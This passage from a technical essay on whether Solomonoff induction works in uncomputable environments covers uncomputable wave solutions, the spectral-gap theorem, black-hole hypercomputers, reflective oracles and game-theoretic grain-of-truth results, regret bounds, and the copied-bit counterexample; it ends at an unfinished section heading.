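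A wave that is symmetric about a centre shows the connection. Let f(r) be its initial height at distance r from the centre, and suppose that it starts at rest and travels at speed 1. At time 1, the parts of the wave that began at distance 1 all arrive at the centre together, and the height there is

u(0, 1) = f(1) + f′(1),

where f′ is the slope of f. It remains to find a computable f whose slope at 1 is uncomputable. We run all programs in parallel and let a(i) be the number of the ith program to halt. Near r = 1, we set

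f(r) = Σ 2^(−a(i)) · 2^(−i) · sin(2^i (r − 1)), summing over i = 1, 2, 3, …

The ith ripple is less than 2^(−i) high, so f is computable to any accuracy by adding up enough of the first ripples. But the ith ripple has slope 2^(−a(i)) at r = 1, and these slopes add up to a number whose kth binary digit is 1 exactly when program k halts. Since f(1) = 0, the height of the wave at the centre at time 1 is this uncomputable number.

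*On Measurement and Computation* (2011) describes a stronger result from 1997, also obtained by building such a number into the initial wave. For any bounded region of space and time, some computable initial wave has a solution that is uncomputable around every point of the region.

The main reply is that the example requires an approximation to match only the wave's height. Two waves can have almost the same height everywhere but very different slopes, and those differences in slope become differences in height when the waves converge on the centre. In mathematical terms, the operation that takes the initial wave to the later one is *unbounded* in the norm that compares heights. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* gives a general theorem that, under mild conditions, a linear operation turns every computable input into a computable output exactly when it is bounded.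 If we use a norm that also compares slopes, the operation becomes bounded, but f no longer counts as computable because its slope at 1 is not computable. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong developed this reply in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, where they argue for notions of computability suited to each space of waves.

Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asked whether anyone could use the example to build a "wave computer" that computes something a Turing machine cannot. An experimenter can control only finitely many features of the initial wave, so she can only prepare a series of increasingly close approximations to it. If only the heights of these approximations converge to those of the initial wave, the resulting waves at time 1 need not converge. If the slopes converge too, the waves at time 1 converge to the uncomputable one, but no algorithm can compute which slopes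 to prepare.

The choice of norm shows that the uncomputability was already in the slopes of the initial wave, but it does not prove that nature could never produce such a wave. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky thought it very unlikely, because f is so complicated, and added that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) shows that a class of wave problems is computable when the first and second derivatives stay below a fixed bound, a condition that f violates. Pitowsky's remark about digits matters more for a predictor, because an instrument of fixed precision reads only a few digits of the wave's height, and any program can contain a few digits.

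### The undecidable spectral gap

The *spectral gap* of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. A material with a gap behaves very differently at low temperatures from one whose energies run continuously upward from the lowest. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can decide whether a material has a gap from a description of the forces between neighbouring particles.

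They built the halting problem into a model material. For each number n, they specified forces between neighbours on a square grid, using the same rule at every site and encoding the digits of n in one of the force strengths.

1. One layer of the model forces the particles into a tiling pattern that never repeats and contains squares of every size that is a power of 4.
2. Along one edge of each square, the lowest-energy state of a second layer encodes the whole history of a computation, which reads n from the force strength and then runs a universal Turing machine on it. Larger squares have room for longer runs.
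3. The forces add a small energy penalty wherever a computation halts.
4. If the machine never halts on n, no square incurs the penalty, and the material has no gap.
5. If it does halt, every sufficiently large square incurs the penalty. The total grows without limit as the grid grows, which leaves a quite different state as the lowest, with a gap of at least 1 above it.

The theorem concerns an infinitely large grid. On any finite grid, the energies come from a finite table of numbers, and a program can calculate them. If an experimenter measured larger and larger samples of such a material, the model would therefore predict a computable list of results. The samples might look gapless up to a very large size and then suddenly show a gap. Cubitt and colleagues point out that no algorithm can work out from the forces at what size this will happen, so extrapolating from finite samples fails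 in general. This counts against the super-bold thesis, but the measurements M would have to predict are still computable.

The model is also highly artificial, as its inventors say. Each particle needs a huge number of possible states, and they did not know whether the result still holds if the forces change slightly. They also left open whether it holds for a single line of particles, and *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) later showed that it does. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extended the result to forces with more of the symmetry found in ordinary physics.

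### Computing with a black hole

General relativity allows Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, in which a traveller can, after a finite time, have someone else's entire endless future in their past. This might let the traveller learn the result of an infinite computation. Copeland and Shagrir regard a design by István Németi's group in Budapest as the most realistic so far for doing this.

1. The observer chooses a program, writes down 0 for "never halts", and sends the program to a computer on Earth.
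2. The computer runs the program and sends her a signal only if it halts.
3. She flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. As she nears its outer horizon, Earth's clocks run faster and faster relative to hers, without limit, so that at some moment on her own clock the computer's endless run is over.
4. If a signal has reached her by then, she changes the 0 to a 1. Otherwise the 0 is correct.

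According to Németi, the hole's rotation would keep her from being torn apart. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in 1993 that the same effect that speeds up Earth's clocks would raise the energy of the signals, perhaps enough to destroy the receiver. The computer would also need unlimited memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2005 that such memory would take an unbounded amount of matter and energy, which appears to conflict with the basic principles of quantum gravity. Németi's group has proposed answers to both objections, but the physics remains controversial.

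Shagrir and Pitowsky, in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, argue that such a device would leave the original thesis untouched, though it might refute the logician Robin Gandy's version for machines. Of these proposals, the device would threaten Solomonoff induction most directly. A single answer is one bit and does no harm, but an observer who could keep getting answers about new programs forever would receive a stream of data that follows an uncomputable law.

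### Quantum randomness

Church showed in 1940 that an infinite random sequence is uncomputable, so Copeland and Shagrir treat true randomness as a challenge to the bold thesis. Solomonoff induction, however, needs only the probabilities to be computable. They are computable for a repeated quantum measurement with two equally likely outcomes, which has the same probability distribution as repeated tosses of a fair coin.

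Whether quantum theory always yields computable probabilities is a harder question. The logician Georg Kreisel complained in 1967 that there was no evidence that it does. Zhong has since proved that the quantum state of a single particle evolves computably, using a notion of computability that Weihrauch describes as close to measurement. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that this is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.

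Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin proved in 2012 that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum measurement, whether some sequence of outcomes will never occur when the measurement is repeated. As with the spectral gap, the question covers infinitely many cases. A program can still calculate the probability of any particular finite sequence from an exact description of the measurement.

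### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make a more sweeping argument in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They assume that a final theory of physics would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms, mechanical rules of inference and enough arithmetic to do physics. Gödel's incompleteness theorem then implies that the system cannot prove every true statement in its language. They take these unprovable truths to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. A complete theory would therefore need what they call non-algorithmic understanding, which they represent by a "truth predicate" that no program can generate. They conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, since any simulation runs on an algorithm.

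Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that limits on what a theory can prove do not limit what a process can do. In John Conway's Game of Life, a few fixed rules determine which cells of a grid are "alive" at the next step. No algorithm can decide in general whether a pattern will ever settle down, yet a computer can run the game because no step depends on the answer. To show that the universe cannot be simulated, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

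This objection seems decisive. Faizal and colleagues cite the spectral gap and similar theorems as empirical support, but those theorems are about models with computable rules. They also overstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, claiming that a formal system can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity. Chaitin's theorem is about proving that particular strings are highly complex. A system can easily prove that s = s for any string s, however complex.

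Other responses disagree about the proposed remedy. Khan (2026), whom Faizal and colleagues thank in their acknowledgments, calls their paper important in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* and asks only that it state more clearly that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature itself and not to human minds. *The meta theory of everything and the retreat into mysticism* (2026) accepts that the undecidability results have deep implications, but calls the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding closer to theology or poetry than to physics.

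### What could count as evidence

No finite record can show whether its source is computable. If a file of n bits holds every instrument reading ever taken, a program only slightly longer than n bits can contain the file and print it, so a computable source fits the data perfectly. An uncomputable source that emits the same file followed by the digits of Ω fits just as well. Observations can be strong evidence against any particular computable law, but some other computable law will always fit them.

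Direct tests run into the same difficulty. If someone found a box that seemed to be a halting oracle, we could confirm its "never halts" answers only where we had a proof. We could check only finitely many answers, and an ordinary program could store all of those in a table. The case that the box is an oracle would therefore have to rest on simplicity. The hypothesis that it reports which programs halt is short and stays the same length, while the computable hypotheses that fit its answers must grow longer without limit as more answers come in.

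Evidence could also come from a theory. If physicists had a well-tested theory of quantum gravity, and it implied that signals from an endless computation can safely reach an observer inside a black hole, the theory's other successes would be evidence that uncomputable data exist. No current theory provides such evidence. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" against even the super-bold thesis in the actual universe, though they think it premature to assert the thesis.

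The known laws of physics, with the wave equation as the best-known exception, give rise to computable functions, which is some evidence that the physical world is computable. But physicists look for laws they can calculate with, so they would probably have found and successfully tested many computable laws even if some others were uncomputable.

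## Other agents as uncomputable environments

An environment can be uncomputable without unusual physics if it contains an agent that acts on M's forecasts. No algorithm can compute those forecasts, so the agent may behave in ways that no algorithm can reproduce. The standard model of such an agent is Hutter's AIXI, which adapts Solomonoff's mixture to environments that respond to actions and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that an agent of this type is not lower semicomputable, although all of its hypotheses are. Its hypotheses therefore do not include a world that contains another such agent.

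### Two predictors playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose they play forever, and each uses M to predict the other's next choice from the other's past choices and cares only about winning the current round. Ann plays the side that is more likely for Bob under M. Bob plays the opposite of the side that is more likely for Ann under M. A fixed rule settles ties, so the game involves no chance.

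Suppose that some algorithm could print Ann's choices. By the convergence theorem M would learn them, and from some round onwards Bob would always win by choosing the opposite of what she chose. An algorithm could then print his choices too, so M would also learn those, and from some round onwards Ann would always win. They cannot both win the same round, so no algorithm can print Ann's choices or, by the same reasoning, Bob's. Letting each player predict from the full record of both players' choices doesn't help, since a similar argument shows that no algorithm could print that record.

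Each player therefore faces an opponent with an uncomputable law, like the source that emits the digits of Ω, even though each player's rule can be stated in one sentence. In every round, the loser assigned a probability of at most 1/2 to the opponent's actual choice, for a log loss of at least one bit. After a thousand rounds, the players' combined loss is at least 1,000 bits, while someone who knew both rules and could carry them out would have had no loss.

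Players without M have a similar problem. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider two ordinary programs that know each other's code and have unlimited computing time. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever chooses. Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help, because a machine with that oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with the same oracle.

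Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding Bob's strategy to Ann's list of hypotheses does not end the problem. Her new beliefs change her best strategy, which may now be missing from Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his best strategy changes too, and Ann's list is out of date again. Stopping the cycle requires a list that already contains the best strategies for players who base their beliefs on that list.

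### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that such a list would lead players to an approximate Nash equilibrium. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer considered players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs, see each other's moves and always act optimally given their beliefs. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, however small ε is. They called this condition on the prior a *grain of truth*.

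Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the resulting problem as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the optimal strategies for players whose beliefs are spread over that class. A class with only the strategies of one equilibrium contains its players' optimal strategies, but leaves them nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because it is uncountable and no prior can dominate every strategy in it.

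A small class of strategies does work for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains, for each round t, a strategy that cooperates until round t and then defects forever, along with one that never defects first. Every strategy in the class switches to defecting forever as soon as the other player defects. After any defection, the best reply is therefore to defect as well. Before that, a player who expects the other to defect soon gains by defecting slightly earlier, so the best reply is always in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this no longer holds if one adds "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Some optimal strategies then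 fall outside the class.

Results by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, suggested that no rich class could work. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise it, Nachbar proved that for many repeated games, including matching pennies, no class can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the moves.
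- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal reply available in the class.

Matching pennies shows roughly how these conditions conflict. Swapping heads and tails in a deterministic version of Ann's supposedly optimal strategy gives Bob a strategy that always plays the opposite of what she plays. Ann could beat this Bob every time if she learned to predict him, but she always loses as long as she follows her strategy.

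Foster and Young added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in games like matching pennies. They showed that the players then fail, with probability 1, to learn to predict each other or to reach equilibrium. A rational player randomises only when two moves have exactly the same expected payoff, and the random amounts make such a tie have probability zero. If neither player randomises, each must either fail to predict the other or pass up a certain win.

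### How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced, provide a way out because they can randomise. Such an oracle takes questions of the form "does machine T print 1 with probability above p?", where p is a fraction. T may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. If T always ends by printing 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

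- If T prints 1 with probability above p, the answer is always yes.
- If T prints 1 with probability below p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed chance of yes.

The hard case is a machine that queries whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. It can make this query because a program can obtain its own code, which is a standard result in computability theory. The table shows what happens for different probabilities of a yes answer.

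| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the machine prints 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | Always yes |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Either, at random |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | Always no |
| 1 | 0 | Always no |

A fixed answer contradicts itself. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine never prints 1, so the answer should have been no. If it always answers no, the machine always prints 1, so the answer should have been yes. Answering yes at random with any chance other than 1/2 also fails, because it moves the machine's probability of printing 1 away from the threshold, and the rules then require a fixed answer. Only a chance of 1/2 is consistent, because the machine then prints 1 exactly half the time and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

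One oracle must satisfy the rules for every machine at once, including machines that query the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues used an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. John Nash had used Kakutani's theorem to prove that games have equilibria.

The definition also covers machines that may run forever. For example, a machine might print 1 with probability 0.3, print 0 with probability 0.5, and never print anything with probability 0.2. The oracle may answer as if the machine's probability of printing 1 were any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs and turns the machine's semimeasure into a proper measure. Other machines can find the chosen number to any accuracy by asking the oracle to compare it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

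### Equilibrium from a single question

Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to build players that are ordinary parts of their environment. Suppose that a player chooses between actions 1 and 0, with expected payoffs u₁ and u₀ on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks the oracle about a machine that prints 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no.

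In one round of matching pennies, let a be the probability that Ann plays heads and b the probability that Bob does. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so the formula gives b, and Ann asks whether b is above 1/2. For Bob the formula gives 1 − a, so he asks whether a is below 1/2. If a were above 1/2, Bob would always play tails. Ann would then always play tails too, so a would be 0, which contradicts the assumption. If a were below 1/2, both would always play heads, so a would be 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore a must be 1/2, and so must b, since any other value of b would make Ann play the same side every time.

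These are the strategies of the game's only equilibrium, and the players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that, in games played once, the oracle answers the players' questions according to the rules exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. However, these players don't learn anything, because each can ask the oracle directly about a world that contains the other.

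### Learning with a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues extended the approach to players who learn. They fixed one reflective oracle and took as hypotheses all the environments that machines with this oracle can simulate. The oracle fills in any lost probability. This class contains every environment with a computable law, and an algorithm can list the machines. They showed that the class also contains a mixture that dominates it, and an optimal strategy for an agent that uses the mixture as its prior. An environment that contains other such agents therefore belongs to the class, which solves the grain of truth problem.

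M also belongs to its own class, but its forecasts are harder to compute than the probabilities in that class. In the reflective-oracle setting, a machine with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts, and other hypotheses can use them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses this property to prove new prediction theorems. Putnam's diagonal construction, in which the data always go against the forecast, no longer produces a contradiction, because the forecast can be exactly 1/2 while the oracle makes the data random.

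The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions and builds up a table of answers:

1. At stage k, the table gives the chance of a yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).
2. To test the table, the procedure runs the machines in those questions for k steps, and checks whether any of their outputs already break the rules.
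3. If the table passes, the procedure looks for a finer table at stage k + 1 that agrees with it up to rounding. If there is none, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees that some path continues forever. The choice at each stage therefore changes only finitely often, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

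A limit-computable reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine with this oracle could compute the oracle's own answers to any desired accuracy. The machine could then compute the oracle's answer to a question about the machine's own output and do the opposite with certainty, which would contradict the oracle even if it answered randomly. The class built on such an oracle therefore includes other agents as hypotheses but not every source that a halting oracle could generate. For example, it excludes the source that emits the digits of Ω, because those digits would solve the halting problem.

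### When Bayesian players reach equilibrium

A grain of truth guarantees that players learn to predict what will happen if they keep acting as they do, but they may still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that the game is matching pennies. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always plays heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. Ann could win every round by always playing heads, and Bob could win every round by playing against her pattern. But each player's prior gives high probability to a world in which any departure from the current pattern leads to zero reward forever, so neither departs from it and neither learns that this belief is false.

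*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap by adding exploration. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that any given player's strategy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1, even if none of them initially knows the game or that other players exist. The players may still fail to cooperate, because *always defect* is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that whether two Thompson samplers reach this equilibrium depends on their priors and on chance.

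Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved one. Their class consists of all *strategies* that a machine with the reflective oracle can compute. It includes every computable strategy and a strategy ζ that dominates all the others. Each player uses ζ to model each opponent, and the best reply to ζ is also in the class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies directly, without added exploration.

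| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best reply | A Nash equilibrium exists in the class |
| The game, but not the strategies | Best reply to their beliefs | Play comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Best reply to their beliefs | They may never reach equilibrium |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | Each is within ε of the best reply, with probability approaching 1 |

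In repeated matching pennies, players who know the game and care mostly about the current round will eventually play heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, because a player who maximises expected payoff never needs to randomise. They randomise here because their two options become exactly equal in value, and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

The class escapes Nachbar's theorem because it fails the condition about deterministic versions. A strategy can ask the oracle in round t what the tth machine on the list would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each makes at least one move that this strategy would never make.

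Wyeth and colleagues' reply to Foster and Young is less satisfying. They point out that their class is countable and does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They also argue that the oracle can make the two options equal in value through its choices for machines that never halt, because those machines are part of the players' beliefs. This answers the mathematical objection, but only because the players' beliefs come from an oracle that can balance them exactly. Foster and Young's result remains a problem for players who must form their beliefs another way.

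The result for Thompson sampling does not cover Solomonoff's prior weights of 2^(−K). To draw a hypothesis at random, a player needs weights that add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute. Solomonoff's weights can only be approximated from below, and their sum is less than 1. The solution for known games allows such weights, but Wyeth and colleagues did not find a way to use them for Thompson sampling.

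### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts what it will observe but treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. An agent that is part of its environment could also be uncertain about its own future actions. Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own behaviour and uses those predictions in place of long-range planning. The proposal assumes that the agent's strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers when predicting itself, but gives no class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

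Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea further with agents whose hypotheses are whole universes. Each hypothesis is a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent's own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose two copies of the same agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. An agent that considers only what its action causes will defect, because its choice has no effect on the other copy. An agent that treats its action as evidence reasons that if it cooperates, its copy probably will too, so it may cooperate. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is for agents that are part of the world they predict.

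A Solomonoff prior encourages this kind of reasoning because it gives shorter programs more weight. A program for a universe with two similar agents can reuse code for both, so it is shorter than one for a universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under such a prior, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment.

They also proved that these agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each acts optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. In unknown games this is a weak guarantee. Any set of deterministic strategies is such an equilibrium under some beliefs, because an agent can keep believing that an action it never tries would be disastrous. Self-AIXI's convergence to optimal long-range planning is also doubtful. The original proof needed a condition on how the agent values actions it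 would not normally take, and Meulemans and colleagues showed that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy it.

The *reflective universal inductor* is an alternative to the reflective oracle, designed for these agents. Its oracle answers questions only about the forecasts of one mixture, whose hypotheses may consult the same oracle. As in M, some probability is lost to programs that never halt, and the oracle does not assign it to an output. But all agents must share the same prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. This limit rules out optimal planning over an unlimited future, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

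### Choosing and sharing an oracle

These multiplayer results all assume that everyone consults the same oracle, but there are many reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Suppose that Ann and Bob drive towards each other and each must keep left or right. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they crash. The game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal chances. Each corresponds to a different oracle. If Ann consults an oracle under which everyone keeps left, and Bob consults one under which everyone keeps right, they will crash. The shared oracle therefore solves a coordination problem that players without one would still face.

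Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify for all players. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, since one agent can use the same oracle for all its beliefs.

The choice of oracle also determines which environments the class contains. If a machine never prints anything, the oracle assigns all of its probability and may do so according to any law. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability law is computable with *some* reflective oracle. One such oracle lets a machine print the digits of Ω, though by the argument above that oracle is not limit computable. The class contains the computable laws whichever oracle one picks, but it is not known whether it contains any others for every oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also do not know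 whether their reflective universal inductor is unique for a given prior.

Even a limit-computable reflective oracle can't be used exactly in practice, because no reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the machine itself and do the opposite. A real player would have to stop the approximation early. If Ann stopped when the approximation gave a probability of 0.6 for playing heads, Bob could repeat her calculation, play tails every time, and win 60% of the rounds.

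## How well Solomonoff induction predicts in an uncomputable world

The convergence theorem does not apply when the data come from an uncomputable source, but M's regret, its extra total loss compared with a given computable predictor, still has a fixed upper bound. This bound holds for every sequence, including the digits of Ω and the moves of an opponent who uses M.

### The regret bound

A predictor that gives probability q to the bit that arrives has a log loss of log₂(1/q) on that bit. Take any computable predictor, and let μ(x) be the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive bits of x. For every string x,

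(M's total loss on x) − (the rival's total loss on x) ≤ K(μ) + c,

where c depends only on the reference machine.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the rival's total loss on x is log₂(1/μ(x)) and M's is log₂(1/M(x)). M's loss minus the rival's is therefore log₂(μ(x)/M(x)). By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^(K(μ) + c), so this difference is at most K(μ) + c. The proof does not depend on where x came from. Sterkenburg gives the same argument for any weighted mixture of predictors.

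Suppose a rival predictor with a 1,000-bit description assigns probability 0.9 to each bit that actually occurs, for a million bits. It loses about 0.152 bits per step, or about 152,000 bits in total. M therefore loses at most about 153,000 bits, plus the machine constant, while a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 loses a million. M's extra loss over the rival averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per step.

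The bound holds even if we choose the rival after seeing the data. A rival that encodes the whole sequence has zero loss, but its description is about as long as the sequence, so the bound on M's loss is correspondingly large. The bound also holds for the normalised version of M, because normalising never lowers the probability of the observed bit.

### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

People often think of the programs in M's mixture as possible worlds, which implies that a user of M is certain the world is computable. The regret bound supports treating each program instead as a forecasting method that someone could follow. M then pools all such methods, and its user has to assume only the original Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can follow any rule a person can.

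Sterkenburg compares this approach with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can guarantee in advance that induction will work, but hoped to show that it works if any method does.

Suppose an orb floating in the solar system emits the digits of Ω, and an astronomer correctly guesses that this is what they are. She may have worked out the first few digits by hand, which gives her a fixed head start, but her theory does not let her predict the rest because she cannot calculate them. M loses about one bit per digit, and no computable method does better in the long run.

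Her theory does help her predict other things. If another source later reveals which programs halt, she can predict its answers with certainty, because they can be calculated from the digits of Ω. She treats the orb's digits as coin flips and then calculates the answers from them. A program can do the same, so M's total loss on the digits and answers together is at most a constant above hers. If the digits were wrong, her calculation might never finish, but M also dominates methods that stall on some data. M can therefore use the orb's digits to predict the answers without containing any hypothesis that predicts the digits themselves. People disagree about whether a reasoner should also be able to *believe* that the orb emits Ω.

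This defence only compares M with computable methods, so if they all predict badly, M may too. It also assumes that the astronomer's reasoning is computable, which someone who thinks the world is uncomputable may doubt. A partial reply is that if she announces her forecasts before each answer, they become part of the data, and "trust her forecasts" is a computable rule even if her intuition is uncomputable.

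### Total loss and accuracy at each step

The bound limits M's total loss but not its error on any particular bit. If the bound allows 1,000 bits of extra loss, M could lose ten bits more than its rival on each of a hundred steps, each time giving the actual bit a probability below 0.001.

More seriously, M can do worse than its rival on some bits forever, as long as it does better on others. This cannot happen if the rival predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, because M cannot do better than zero loss, but a rival that incurs some loss at every step leaves M room to do better. The convergence theorem rules out such lasting trade-offs with probability 1 if the data come from the rival's own computable law, but the regret bound does not rule them out for data from other sources.

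Sterkenburg points out that it would be unreasonable to require a mixture to converge on every sequence where one of its members does. In fact, for any two Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

### A copied bit that M never becomes sure of

In a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11, the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit copies the one before. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits. They studied whether M does too, a question that had been open for six years. The question matters for classification because a simple rule may determine each label even if no computable law generates the examples.

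A natural alternative predictor gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and each even bit a probability of 1, so it has a loss of one bit per pair. By the regret bound, M has a loss of at most one bit per pair plus a constant. Yet Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence with this pattern on which M's probability for the even bits does not converge to 1.

1. Choose a number n and start with the empty string z. Run the approximation that rises towards M. Whenever it shows that z0 or z1 has a probability above 2^(−n), add the *other* bit to z.
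2. Each addition gives up more than 2^(−n) of probability, so there can be fewer than 2^n additions. When they stop, M gives z0 and z1 at most 2^(−n) each.
3. A program can carry out these steps knowing only n, so M(z) is at least about 1/n². For n = 20, if we ignore constants, M gives z a probability of at least 1/400 but gives its two continuations together at most about 1/500,000. After z, M is therefore nearly certain that no further bit will come.
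4. Join such strings together for larger and larger n, choosing each n large enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings. Then write every bit twice.

Programs that stall at the end of one of these strings have counterparts that print the doubled version and stall just before the final copy. These counterparts infinitely often hold a share of M's probability that does not shrink to zero, so M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. M does not predict the wrong bit either, because the missing probability goes to neither bit. Lattimore and colleagues note that M's probability for the correct bit always stays above some positive constant.

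M thus loses at least a fixed amount on infinitely many even bits, and these losses add up without limit. Since M's total loss is at most a constant above the rival's, M must offset its losses on the even bits by predicting the odd bits better than a coin would. The total loss alone therefore doesn't show the failure on the even bits.

### Whether M learns that two orbs agree

Suppose two orbs both emit the digits of Ω and take turns, so that each digit appears twice in a row. The data then have exactly the copied-bit pattern, and M's total loss is again at most one bit per pair plus a constant. But M may not learn that the orbs agree. Whether its probability for the second orb's correct digit converges to 1 can depend on the choice of universal machine. The following program shows how this convergence can fail.

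1. The program builds a number r by flipping a coin for each binary digit.
2. After printing the nth digit as the first orb's output, it flips a coin for the next digit. It then waits until the rising approximation to Ω exceeds the number formed by the first n + 1 digits of r.
3. If the wait ends, it prints the nth digit again as the second orb's output, prints digit n + 1 as the first orb's next output, and goes back to step 2.

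Suppose the digits printed so far match Ω. If Ω's next digit is 1, the wait ends whichever way the coin lands. If Ω's next digit is 0, the wait ends only if the coin gives 0, because a 1 would put the number above Ω. In that case the program waits forever half the time, just before printing the second orb's copy.

| Next digit of Ω | Probability of the second orb's copy | Probability of the first orb's next digit | Total loss |
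|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |

The program has the same total loss as a rival who is certain that the orbs agree and treats each new digit as a coin flip. But half the time, the program gives the second orb's copy of the digit a probability of only 1/2.

A universal machine could run this program unless its input begins with a certain run of zeros, in which case it would behave like U on the rest of the input. If the run is long enough, the program dominates the machine's forecasts on this sequence. The probability that this machine's M assigns to the orbs agreeing then never converges to 1, although M's total loss stays within a constant of the rival's.

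Normalising solves this problem. The program never prints a wrong copy, so normalising assigns all its probability to the right one. The defender's claim is therefore true of normalised M, but not of M in general.

### How normalised M finds a pattern

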